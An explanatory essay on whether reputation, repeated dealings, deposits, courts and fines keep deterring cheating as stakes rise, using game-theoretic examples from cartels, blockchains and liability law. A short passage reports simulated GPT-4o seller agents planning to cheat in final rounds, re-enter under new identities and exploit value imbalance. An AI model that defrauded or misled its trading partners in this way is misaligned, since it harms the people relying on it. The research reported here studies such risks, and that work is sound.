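# Do cooperation mechanisms that hold at low stakes collapse as stakes grow?

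## What it means for the stakes to grow

People, firms and computer programs often depend on others who could gain by cheating. Cooperation mechanisms, such as contracts, reputations, deposits and shared ledgers, can give even a purely self-interested participant reason to keep his word. Many of them work well when the sums are modest. The stakes of an interaction are how much its participants can win or lose, and economists have long worried that a mechanism that works at low stakes may fail at high ones. This worry has returned with software agents that buy, sell and hold money for their users.

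In an online marketplace, a seller can earn a high trust score through small, honest sales while cheating on large ones. Researchers call this the value imbalance problem. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a seller who honestly completes 198 sales of a one-dollar SIM card, earning 198 good ratings, but cheats two buyers who pay about $700 each for a phone. Under the scoring method eBay used at the time, 198 good ratings out of 200 make a trust score of 0.99. The seller therefore looks very safe to the next person shopping for a phone, even though nearly nine-tenths of the seller's revenue came from the two frauds. The paper also cites real eBay frauds, including one by a Californian who cheated buyers out of more than US$300,000.

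The seller with 198 honest sales may be someone who would not cheat for any amount of money, or someone who has had no reason to cheat so far because the money they could steal was worth less than their reputation. Buyers cannot tell which from the ratings until someone hands over a large sum.

### The dilemma and the devices built around it

Game theorists model the trader's position with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested on two colleagues in 1950. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect, which in a trade means keeping or breaking one's side of the bargain. Each receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the other receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Defecting then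 gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, since T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Two self-interested players therefore each end up with P, when they could both have had R.

Ordinary exchange has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill and Rose each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Suppose each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, where k is greater than 1. Then P is V, R is kV, S is zero, and T is V + kV, because the cheat ends up with both caps. The gain from cheating, T − R, is V, the value of the cap the cheat should have handed over. If they were trading ships instead, V would be much larger, but all the payoffs scale with V, so the dilemma would be no harder. Between self-interested strangers who will never meet again, even the swap of caps fails. Whether an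 exchange succeeds depends on the mechanism people add to it, and on whether that mechanism's penalty keeps pace with V.

A commitment device is anything that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change the payoff from breaking the promise, from "hard" ones, which remove the option, as when an invader burns his own boats so that he cannot retreat. Reputation is a soft device because a player who breaks a promise loses his good name. Either kind can resolve the dilemma if it lets one player commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, because the other player then does best by cooperating.

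A soft device has limited strength, so a large enough prize for defecting can outweigh it. A hard device has no such limit, provided that it really is hard. Much research on cooperation between AI agents relies on a hard device by assuming that an agent can credibly commit to running a particular piece of source code, but *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) questions whether this assumption is realistic. The commitment is only a soft device if somebody can bribe, hack or outvote whatever enforces the code.

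Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, show how that can happen. Many computers have to agree on one record of who has paid whom, which is called consensus. In permissionless consensus, the participants are anonymous and can join or leave freely. The system pays them to maintain the record, and in a dispute the version backed by the most computing power, or the most deposited coins, wins. Anyone who gathers a majority can therefore rewrite the record, for instance to spend the same coins twice. This is called a majority attack. Computer scientists traditionally expressed the security of consensus as a fraction: the record is safe as long as fewer than a third, or a half, of the machines misbehave. Budish (2024) argues in *Trust at Scale* that where anyone can join, the test should instead compare what it would cost an attacker to exceed that fraction with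 what he would gain. The same comparison between the cost of cheating and the gain from it applies to the phone seller.

### The honesty condition

The gain from defection is what a participant gets by cheating, beyond what honesty would have paid at that moment. The loss from defection is what cheating costs the cheater, in attack expenses, lost future dealings, fines or forfeited deposits. A participant who cares about nothing else stays honest as long as

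gain from defection ≤ loss from defection.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when no participant does better by cheating. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, stated the condition for agreements that no outsider enforces: a party leaves exactly when the immediate gain from leaving exceeds the present value of its expected gains from staying, which depends on how heavily it discounts the future. Between firms, the loss from leaving may be mostly future business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite earlier evidence, which they call sketchy, that businesses seldom threaten one another with legal action and rely on this loss instead. For a blockchain, the gain is the value of attack, which is what a successful attacker can take before costs, and the loss is what the attack costs the attacker.

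When cheating may go unnoticed, the expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop whose buyers and sellers are copies of the language model GPT-4o. A seller earns $4 on an honestly described high-quality item and $6 on a falsely labelled poor one, so cheating earns an extra $2. Sellers may vouch for an item with an $8 deposit, which they forfeit if a buyer challenges the label and it is false. Although the deposit is four times the gain from cheating, it deters a seller only if buyers challenge at least a quarter of false labels, which brings the expected loss to at least $2.

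### Three ways for stakes to grow

Suppose a trader can gain 50 by cheating but would lose future business worth 100, so honesty pays. "Higher stakes" can mean any of the changes below, which have different effects on the trader's incentive to stay honest.

| What changes | Gain from defection | Expected loss from defection | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| All payoffs rise a thousandfold | 50,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
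| Only the prize for cheating rises | 150 | 100 | No |
| The chance of discovery falls from certainty to 40 per cent | 50 | 40 | No |

The thousandfold rise is uniform scaling, the multiplication of every payoff by the same number. Standard utility theory predicts that this will not change behaviour. Utilities are numbers that represent a person's preferences among outcomes and gambles, and like degrees of temperature they have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by a positive number therefore leaves every preference unchanged, as well as every best reply to what the other player does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, describe the result as the same game written in different units. They add that behaviour should stay the same only if the player cares about nothing beyond the stated payoffs and does not react to how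 the numbers look. Tests on both people and language models have found departures from the prediction.

Some of the reasons are easy to see, and they do not all work in the same direction. One is that wealth limits how much a person can lose. If the penalty in the example is a fine, multiplying every payoff by a thousand raises it to 100,000, but a trader who owns 30,000 can lose no more than that. If he can also hide the takings, he weighs a loss of at most 30,000 against a gain of 50,000.

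The moral deterrent to cheating may also stay fixed as the stakes grow. For example, a trader might gain 110 by cheating but lose 100 in business and have a bad conscience that he would pay 20 to avoid. He stays honest because the total loss of 120 exceeds the gain. If the money is multiplied by 1,000 and his conscience stays the same, he would gain 110,000 and lose only 100,020, so cheating becomes worthwhile.

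Aversion to risk can favour honesty as stakes grow. A trader with savings of 1,000 might cheat for a 60 per cent chance of gaining 50, with a 40 per cent chance of losing 50. She might well refuse the same odds on 750, because she could lose three-quarters of her savings.

Relative growth means that the gain from defection grows faster than the loss. In the phone seller's case, the gain from cheating rose from one dollar to 700 while the reputation at risk stayed about the same. People entrust large sums mostly to those with a valuable reputation to protect, but this may not keep the temptation to cheat from growing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a software agent that can abandon its identity and start again under a new one. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which raises both the future income it would forfeit by cheating and the sum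 it holds on any given day. The paper proves that the temptation to cheat increases with reputation when that sum grows fast enough relative to the future income. The proof covers only the direction of the change, and the temptation can rise for a long time without ever making cheating worthwhile.

Their model also brings out a difference between kinds of penalty. Let v be the money in the agent's care, θ the share of it that the agent could steal, f its honest fee and κ the deposit it would forfeit, with the fee and the deposit also counted as shares of v. Starting again under a new name costs a fixed amount K. Leaving aside the cost of good service and of tying up the deposit, cheating beats honesty in the current period when

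(θ − f − κ) × v > K.

Suppose an agent could steal 90 per cent of the money it holds, earns a 2 per cent fee, and would have to pay 500 for a new identity. Without a deposit, cheating becomes profitable once the agent holds about 570. A deposit of half the money raises that threshold to about 1,320, and a deposit of 88 per cent removes it. Raising the cost of a new identity also raises the threshold, but a large enough sum will always exceed it. Gatta and colleagues stress that this comparison leaves out future income, which may keep the agent honest well above these amounts.

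Finally, stakes can grow without any change to the payoffs set by the rules, when a participant becomes able to reach larger prizes or escape detection: a clerk learns to forge a signature, or a program receives the password to an account. The condition depends on what a particular participant can do, so a mechanism that works for one may fail with a more capable successor under the same rules. Lei and colleagues asked their simulated sellers about their plans in a version of the shop where ratings were the only check on them. All of them planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating no longer carries a penalty. 63 per cent planned to return under a new identity, and 23 per cent planned to exploit value imbalance. These figures come from five runs of a single model, and Lei and colleagues treat them as directional. Still, the two most common plans both work by reducing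 the loss from cheating and involve no larger prize.

### Collapse, gradual weakening, and survival at a higher price

A calculating participant turns dishonest once the gain from cheating exceeds the loss. The trader who would lose 100 is honest at a gain of 99 and dishonest at 101. If everyone faces similar gains and losses, or if a single defector can do all the damage, the mechanism collapses at that threshold with little warning.

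Cooperation declines more gradually in a group whose members value their future business differently. Suppose the future business of 100 traders is worth between 50 and 250, spread evenly. When the gain from defection is 50, practically all of them are honest. At 150 half of them cheat, and at 250 nearly all do. This gradual weakening gives buyers time to notice and adjust. It can still end in a collapse if the mechanism needs a minimum share of honest participants. A ledger that depends on an honest majority, for example, may lose honest participants one by one without harm until attackers hold more than half.

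A mechanism may also hold because someone keeps raising the loss from cheating to match the gain, through larger deposits, closer inspection or more computers securing the system. Nobody cheats, but the cost of preventing cheating grows. Budish argues that for permissionless consensus, it grows in proportion to the value of an attack. If the cost exceeds what the parties gain from dealing with each other, they will stop dealing. Cooperation then ends without anyone defecting, so its collapse would not show up in a count of frauds.

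Each kind of evidence covers only part of this question. Theory can identify the point at which the condition fails for participants with given aims, but not how many real participants have those aims. Working blockchains expose large sums of real money to strangers, but nobody varies the sums on purpose, and when no attack has occurred, it is hard to know whether the cost of attacking is the reason. In experiments with people, researchers can change one payoff and hold the rest constant, but the sums are usually too small to change anyone's life. Experiments with AI agents allow a far wider range of payoffs. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games with payoffs from a hundredth of the baseline to a thousand times the baseline. But those payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, and a model's response to them is weak evidence of what it would do with an account under its control.

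## Cooperation sustained by future dealings

The simplest penalty for cheating is the loss of the other party's future business, which requires no court or deposit. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that many agreements hold only because both sides expect further chances to deal, which a betrayal would destroy and which are worth more than the momentary gain from cheating. Game theorists have since expressed this idea as an inequality that can be used to calculate how large the gain from cheating can be before cooperation fails.

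### How large a prize the future can outweigh

Suppose two traders deal with each other once a year, with no fixed end. Each earns τ in a year when both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets b, which is more than τ, and if both cheat, they get nothing. Each trader is honest until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, a rule known as grim trigger.

The traders also value later payoffs less than today's. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) defines it as ordinary time discounting multiplied by the chance that the relationship survives to the next round. If a trader values next year's money at 95 per cent of today's and thinks her partner has an 80 per cent chance of still being in business, her δ is 0.76.

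Permanent honesty is worth τ + δτ + δ²τ and so on, which adds up to τ/(1 − δ). Cheating brings b today and nothing afterwards. Subtracting this year's honest income from both gives the condition for honesty, in the form that Budish uses:

b − τ ≤ δτ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from defection. The right side is the loss, the present value of all later years of honest trade. If τ is 10 and δ is 0.9, that later trade is worth 90, so the traders stay honest as long as b is at most 100. If δ is 0.76, it is worth about 32 and the limit on b falls to about 42.

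Solving the condition for δ gives δ ≥ (b − τ)/b, which doesn't change when b and τ grow by the same factor. Two merchants who can trust each other with crates can therefore trust each other with shiploads, provided that all their later deals are shiploads too. If b grows while τ stays the same, the required δ eventually exceeds the merchants' actual δ, and honesty fails.

However patient players are, a large enough prize will tempt them to stop cooperating. This is consistent with the results known as folk theorems, which take the prize as given. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) explains that when players can see each other's actions perfectly, the threat of ending cooperation is enough to sustain it if they are patient enough. But a larger prize requires more patience. With τ at 10, a prize of 1,000 requires a δ of 0.99 and a prize of 10,000 requires 0.999. If a round is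 a year, a δ of 0.999 allows at most a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the relationship ends, even if the traders are not at all impatient.

### Cartels in a boom

The two traders face the same stakes every year, but Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied what happens when the stakes rise and fall. They modeled a cartel whose members agree to keep prices high and can enforce the agreement only by threatening a price war. The cooperation harms customers, but the members have the same incentive problem as honest traders. In each period, the firms see how strong demand is and then set prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for that period, but from then on every firm sells at cost.

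Suppose two firms share a market equally, and each period is equally likely to be a slump or a boom, regardless of earlier periods. At the full cartel price, each firm earns 5 in a slump and 25 in a boom. If the firms could always hold that price, each would expect to earn 15 per period. With a discount factor of 0.6, those future profits would be worth 0.6/0.4 × 15 = 22.5 to each firm. In a slump, a firm that undercuts gains the other firm's 5 but loses the 22.5, so undercutting is not worthwhile. In a boom, it gains the other firm's 25, which is more than it loses, so the firms cannot sustain the full cartel price.

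The firms can save the cartel by charging less in booms, because a lower price leaves less for a cheat to take. Let x be what each firm earns in a boom at the reduced price, so that undercutting gains x. Reducing x to 22.5 is not enough. It makes future booms less profitable too, and the future is then worth only about 20.6. The gain from undercutting and the value of the future become equal when

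x = 0.6/0.4 × (5 + x)/2,

which gives x = 15. The most the firms can sustain in the boom is therefore a joint profit of 30. Nobody cheats at that price, and the threatened price war never happens.

The limit of 30 would be the same if the boom were larger. If the full cartel price could earn 500 in a boom, the firms would still have to cut the price until their joint profit was 30. The sustainable profit does depend on how much the firms care about the future:

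| Discount factor δ | Joint profit in a slump | Highest sustainable joint profit in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 10 | about 16 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| Below 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperation can shrink to what the future will support, rather than disappear at once, only because firms can set any price between the cartel's and the competitive one. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, a 1984 working paper by Rotemberg and Saloner, also considers firms that must choose one of those two prices. In that case, the expectation of high stakes can destroy cooperation at low stakes too. In the example, such firms would earn nothing in booms, which would reduce the value of the future to 0.6/0.4 × 2.5 = 3.75. That is less than the 5 that a firm gains by undercutting in a slump, so the cartel would fail in slumps as well, although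 the same firms could hold the price if they only ever faced slumps.

Higher stakes also increase the temptation to cheat only if the cheat can capture the larger gain. In a numerical example with five firms whose costs rise with output, Rotemberg and Saloner found that the cartel's price fell as demand grew but began to rise again in the strongest booms. By then an undercutting firm could not profitably serve the extra customers, so the extra demand did not add to the temptation. Evidence from real industries is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found some of the price movements that the model predicts, but little sign of price wars in booms.

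### Paying for a reputation worth keeping

Members of a cartel can see each other's prices, but a customer often cannot judge goods until after paying for them. Klein and Leffler asked when the hope of repeat business would keep a seller honest about quality. They assumed that sellers place no value on honesty itself, that no court enforces promises about quality, and that news of a single fraud reaches every buyer. Even when every buyer hears of a fraud, the hope of repeat business does not keep a seller honest if competition drives the price down to the cost of good work, because the seller then makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when customers leave.

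Buyers therefore have to pay more than good work costs. In a simplified version of the model, an item costs 10 to make well and 6 to make badly, so a fraud saves the seller 4. Let p be the premium that buyers pay above 10, and r the interest rate over the time between purchases. The seller's future premiums are worth p/r per item, so the seller does at least as well by staying honest if p/r is at least 4. If buyers return every year and interest is 5 per cent a year, a premium of 0.20 is enough. If they return only once in ten years, r is about 63 per cent and the premium has to be about 2.50.

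Competitors who want a share of this premium cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers would take a low price as a sign of bad quality. They compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their good name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. The same reasoning explains why a company might want to publicize how much it paid a celebrity to endorse its product, since a firm that planned to cheat could not expect to earn the money back.

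The premium deters cheating on ordinary sales, but it can fail to deter cheating on an unusually large order. Suppose the seller makes 1,000 items per period at a premium of 0.20 each. His future premiums are worth 4,000, equal to what he would save by making one period's goods badly. If a customer orders 5,000 items at once, cheating on that order would save him 20,000. Paying more for the order would not deter him, because he keeps the extra money whether he is honest or not. Only later profits can deter him, and a firm with many products may have enough of them if customers would respond to one fraud by abandoning the whole range.

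A seller can sometimes create the exceptional transaction himself by suddenly selling far more than usual. At 5 per cent interest, a seller who can cheat on ten times his normal output needs a premium of about 3.64 instead of 0.20. At 21 times, no premium is enough, because a higher price adds at least as much to the proceeds of the fraud as to the value of staying honest. Klein and Leffler give money as an example. It costs almost nothing to print, so a private issuer could gain enormously from one burst of printing, which they see as a reason governments usually supply it.

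### Detection and outside options

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers always discover a fraud. In practice some frauds go unnoticed, which lowers the expected loss from cheating. A larger prize may make detection even less likely, because it gives the seller reason to conceal the fraud more carefully.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when evidence of cheating is ambiguous. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* describes two firms that agree to restrict their output but can observe only the market price. A low price could mean that one of them has cheated or that demand is weak. If they start a price war whenever the price is low, they will sometimes punish honest behaviour, which makes the partnership less valuable. If they overlook low prices, cheating becomes safer. Schelling noted that people often respond by basing the bargain on something they can observe. For example, someone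 who buys votes in a secret ballot may pay only if the candidate wins.

The condition for honesty also assumes that a cheat earns nothing after the relationship ends. If he can earn u per round elsewhere, cheating costs him only τ − u per round. With τ at 10 and δ at 0.9, an outside option worth 8 per round reduces his total loss from 90 to 18. Suppose we know only the monetary payoffs in one repeated prisoner's dilemma and that its players can sustain cooperation. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) shows that this does not guarantee cooperation will survive in another dilemma where mutual defection pays even slightly more, however the other payoffs change.

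A cheat's best outside option may be a new partner who does not know his history. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) gives a condition for stable cooperation when players can start again. The condition amounts to requiring a probation period, in which new partners do not yet cooperate and which a cheat has to repeat. In the usual notation for prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a cheat loses R − P in each round of probation, and his total discounted loss must be at least his gain from cheating, T − R. If T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, two rounds of probation are enough. If T rises to 9, four are necessary, and if the gain from cheating exceeds 18, no probation is long enough. Larger gains from cheating therefore require longer probation, which honest newcomers also have to go through.

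### When the relationship grows with the stakes

So far, the gain from cheating has mostly grown while the value of future dealings stayed the same. One objection is that larger stakes often make the relationship more valuable too. When a supplier's orders double, the amount it could steal doubles, and so does the business it could lose by stealing.

In some cases the value of the relationship grows faster than the temptation to cheat. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* models reviewers at a scientific conference who arrange to review each other's papers and give inflated scores. Let g be the average benefit of the partner's favour and w what a reviewer loses by returning it. A reviewer who cheats accepts the favour and avoids losing w, so the arrangement lasts only if the discount factor δ is at least w/g. If an accepted paper becomes more valuable while w stays the same, w/g falls and the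 reviewers find it easier to keep colluding, because cheating still gains a reviewer only w.

Expected growth also helps sustain cooperation. If the honest income of 10 in the first example grew by 5 per cent a year, the future would be worth about 172 instead of 90. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that a seller needs a smaller premium to stay honest if its customers expect its sales to grow.

Rotemberg and Saloner's result depends on booms being temporary. In their model, a boom this period does not change the chance of one in the next, so it raises the gain from undercutting but not the value of future cooperation. If instead each boom or slump had a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next period, future cooperation would be worth about 32 to each of the two firms during a boom. A firm would gain only 25 by undercutting, so the two could hold the full cartel price.

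Cooperation can also keep the stakes high. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes a game with a rich state, in which cooperation brings a large benefit, and a poor state, in which it brings a smaller one. The players reach or stay in the rich state only if both cooperate. A player who cheats in the rich state therefore moves both of them to the poor one, which adds to what the player loses by cheating when the stakes are high.

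The optimist's reply works best when the large deal is one of many. Budish, who uses the repeated-game condition as a benchmark for blockchains, points out that in finance the reward for honesty is the gain from the trade, while the reward for cheating is closer to the whole sum. Suppose an intermediary earns a thousandth of each sum it transfers. It stays honest only if its future business is worth the fees from about a thousand transfers of the same size. This requirement is the same whether its transfers are all small or all large, and a busy bank may well meet it. But if the intermediary receives one transfer a hundred times larger than usual, its future business would have to be worth the fees from about 100,000 ordinary transfers. Budish concludes that high-value finance usually needs support from law and collateral.

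### The last round and the decisive prize

If both parties know which deal will be their last, nothing deters cheating in it. Each expects the other to cheat then, so good behaviour in the second-to-last deal earns no reward, and they cheat in that one as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, so they never cooperate. This argument is known as backward induction (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, *Refundable Deposits*, 2026). Klein and Leffler similarly concluded that no premium, however high, will make a firm supply good quality if everyone knows its closing date. If buyers know only that the firm will close some day, the premium can still work, although some unlucky buyers will be cheated in its last period.

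*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) notes, however, that people in experiments tend to cooperate at the start, especially in longer games, and less as the end approaches. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a theory in which cooperation can survive a known end. Each player decides how reliably to follow grim trigger and must be equally reliable in every round, so he cannot plan to defect only in the last one. If T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, full cooperation is possible in any game of at least three rounds. The size of T still matters, since raising it to 9 would increase the minimum to seven rounds.

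Very high stakes can create a last round in a relationship that had no set end. A business partner who empties the company's accounts may have enough to retire on, and so no longer need anyone's trust. A general who seizes the state may leave nobody able to punish him. If nobody can, the right side of the condition is zero, however long and profitable the relationship was.

The prospect of such a prize can weaken cooperation long before it arrives. Suppose that τ is 10 and δ is 0.95, which makes the future worth 190, and that each round then gains a 10 per cent chance that a decisive prize appears and ends the relationship. The discount factor falls to 0.855 and the future is worth about 59, not counting what each side gets from the final grab. A temptation of 100, which the partners could have resisted when the future was worth 190, is now too large.

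Schelling feared something similar in the Cold War. If East and West settled all their minor disputes, only the "ultimate issue" of territory and arms would remain, and they might then be unable even to open talks on it. He proposed dividing a single large exchange into parts. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, either may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Strictly, backward induction still applies, because both know which instalment is the last. But a cheat can now gain only a little at the other's expense, so a modest concern for reputation or conscience may outweigh the gain. This remedy does not work for a prize that cannot be divided, such as control of a company.

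Another solution is to give the players something they can still lose in the final round. Salizzoni and colleagues propose a scheme in which each player may pay a small deposit to a neutral intermediary after every round. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends, but a player who cheats forfeits it. Ten deposits of 4 would cover a gain of 40 from cheating in the eleventh round. The scheme can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of only two or three rounds, and paying the deposits is in each player's interest. But the players must be able to rely on the intermediary, who ends up holding everyone's money. The deposits must also total at least what a player could gain by cheating at the end, so deterring cheating over a decisive prize requires players to have assets on the scale of the prize.

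## Courts, fines and posted bonds

Two strangers who will never deal again can trade safely if a court will punish whoever cheats, because the penalty does not depend on the value of their relationship. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed such penalties by assuming that offenders weigh costs and benefits like anybody else. Suppose a cheat gains Y and has a probability p of being convicted and fined f. The fine deters anyone who is indifferent to risk if the expected penalty, pf, is greater than Y.

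Raising p, the probability of conviction, takes more police, judges and juries, while raising f, the fine, costs society almost nothing because a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else. A state could therefore save money by convicting one offender in a thousand and fining him more than a thousand times his gain. If the gain from cheating rose tenfold, the state would only have to multiply the fine by ten. Becker cautioned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and that early estimates from American states suggested the likelihood of conviction deterred felonies more than the severity of the sentence did. If so, rare but enormous penalties deter less than the product pf implies.

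### Why one court can protect many transactions

Budish uses a small game to show what a court adds. Party 1 decides whether to deal with Party 2, who can then be honest or steal a sum V. An honest deal earns each of them τ. Without a court, Party 2 would steal, so Party 1 refuses to deal and neither earns τ. Now suppose Party 1 can pay to sue, and the court sees exactly what happened, returns V and fines Party 2. Stealing would now bring Party 2 a fine instead of a profit, so he is honest. Party 1 agrees to deal and never has to sue.

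Because Party 2 has to give back the amount he stole, V, the same fine deters him however large V is, provided the court always discovers the truth. If it did so only nine times in ten, Party 2 would keep V in the tenth case, and the fine would have to be about a ninth of V to deter him. The game also implies that a court can fail at low stakes and work at higher ones, since nobody will sue over a sum smaller than the cost of suing.

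When the threat of punishment deters cheating, few cases reach court, so courts can protect a great deal of trade at little extra cost. If police and courts cost a fixed 1 million, they add 1 per cent to the cost of 100 million of trade, but only 0.01 per cent to the cost of 10 billion. For American finance, Budish puts a rough upper limit of $1 trillion a year on the cost of trust, counting all public spending on police, prisons and courts plus the value added by the financial industry. Spread over at least $1 quadrillion of transactions, this is no more than 0.1 per cent of their value.

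He compares two ways of protecting a bank. If it has only guards, overcoming them must cost a robber more than the vault holds. If the robber also has to face police reinforcements and the risk of prison, a few guards may be enough. Say the vault holds 1 million, the police would cost the robber 300,000 to overcome, and he faces a 50 per cent chance of a prison term that he would pay 1.2 million to avoid. Together these deter him from any prize up to 900,000, so the guards only have to add a little over 100,000 to his costs. The same police can protect a hundred other banks, as long as robbers do not attack many of them at once.

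These savings come from the number of transactions, not their size. If the vault held 10 million and nothing else changed, the guards would have to impose a cost of more than 9.1 million. Either the bank would have to pay for those guards or the state would have to find a heavier punishment, and punishments can only be so heavy.

### What an offender is able to lose

Since a fine cannot take more than W, the wealth that a court can reach, an offender who can hide what he stole has an expected loss of at most pW. No fine, however large, will deter him from a gain above that. For someone with 30,000, the chance of conviction has to rise with the gain:

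| Gain from cheating | Lowest chance of conviction that deters it |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 10 per cent |
| 15,000 | 50 per cent |
| 30,000 | 100 per cent |
| Above 30,000 | None is high enough |

Enforcement therefore becomes expensive well before it becomes impossible. At low stakes the state can rely on large fines and few police, but as the gains approach the offender's wealth it has to catch nearly every offender. Recovering the stolen money lets the state deter much larger thefts. With a 90 per cent chance of conviction, the largest gain it can deter is 27,000 if the offender can hide his takings and 270,000 if the court can always seize them along with his own wealth.

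Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes offenders who escape detection from those who cannot pay. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of conviction, but it has no effect on someone who has no assets left.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies how this affects people and firms that might cause accidents. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would not have to pay for most of that damage.

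How much wealth a person must have at risk before he takes care depends on the legal rule. Suppose a precaution costs 2,000 and reduces the chance of an accident that does 100,000 of damage from 10 to 5 per cent. It saves 5,000 in expected damage, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident he causes. Someone with only 30,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves him just 1,500 and he does not take it. Under a negligence rule, only careless injurers pay, so the same precaution removes a 10 per cent chance of losing all 30,000. That is worth 3,000 to him, and he takes it. He would need 40,000 to take the precaution under strict liability but only 20,000 under the negligence rule.

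One remedy Shavell considers is to require liability insurance, so that the insurer pays for the harm. If the insurer can observe how careful the injurer is and charge him accordingly, he will take proper care. If it cannot, he may take less care than he did when his own savings were at risk. Another is to exclude anyone without a minimum level of assets, but that may shut out useful businesses. A chemical plant, for example, might do $2 million of damage in a bad accident but only $100,000 on average, and an owner who could easily afford the average may not have $2 million. Shavell (2005) returns to this trade-off in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A third is to hold someone else liable, such as an employer or parent company, which works if that party has assets and can control what the injurer does. The same issue arises with software agents that own nothing.

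Prison can deter people who cannot pay a fine. Becker cites a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines, and he argues that prison or another punishment has to supplement a fine whenever the harm exceeds the offender's resources. With prison, courts can deter people from larger gains, but there is still a limit. If a court can take all of a person's 30,000 and also impose a sentence that he considers as bad as losing another 500,000, a 50 per cent chance of conviction deters him from gains of up to 265,000. Longer sentences would raise that figure, at a cost to the public, but *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that governments also have to respect fairness and constitutional rules that punishments should fit the crime. Budish puts the final limit at the value of the offender's life and assets.

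### Keeping the enforcers honest

All of this assumes that officials enforce the law. But higher fines also mean larger bribes, because an offender who faces a fine of 1 million would pay an official almost that much to overlook the offence. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed giving officials something valuable to lose, either pay above what they could earn elsewhere or a bond that they forfeit if caught taking bribes.

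Suppose corrupt officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovery and keep the bribe even if they are found out. The bond must then be at least ten times the bribe:

bond ≥ bribe / chance of discovery.

Deterring a bribe of 10,000 takes a bond of 100,000, and deterring a bribe of 1 million takes a bond of 10 million. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve these bonds. Higher pay can also deter bribery, because a dismissed official loses the extra pay he would have received later. At 5 per cent interest, an extra 5,000 a year over a long career is worth about 100,000, enough to deter the smaller bribe. Deterring the larger one would take an extra 500,000 a year.

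High pay deters misconduct less as an official nears retirement, since he has little future salary to lose. Becker and Stigler proposed charging him an entrance fee when he takes the job, paying him the interest on it each year as part of his salary, and returning its value as a pension if he leaves with a clean record. Honest officials then earn no more over their careers than they would elsewhere, and they have as much to lose on their last day as on their first. But few people could afford an entrance fee of 10 million, and if the state lends or gives them the money, it takes on the cost itself.

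Becker and Stigler also suggested letting enforcers share the compensation they win for victims. An enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. This incentive grows with the fine, so nobody has to adjust salaries when the stakes rise. But the enforcer cannot collect more than the offender can pay, so the offender's wealth limits this arrangement too.

### When firms outgrow the courts

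Wealthy offenders can pay large fines, which should make them easier to deter, but they can also afford to fight the legal system. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, argue that this is why American courts lost control of big business in the late nineteenth century. They call such resistance "subversion", which includes bribery and intimidation as well as legal ways of escaping justice, such as endless delay.

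In their model, the cost of a firm's safety precautions and the damage from its accidents both grow in proportion to its size, S. Getting out of a penalty costs a fixed amount X, so a firm that faces a fine above X will pay X instead. Bigger firms need bigger fines to make precautions worthwhile, so any fine large enough to make a very big firm take precautions will exceed X.

Suppose that precautions cost 1 per unit of size and reduce the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent. Suppose also that a safety inspector would catch a careless firm half the time, and that X is 1,000.

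| Rule | Smallest fine that works | Largest firm it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: pay for every accident | 20 × S | 50 |
| Negligence: pay only for accidents after careless conduct | 10 × S | 100 |
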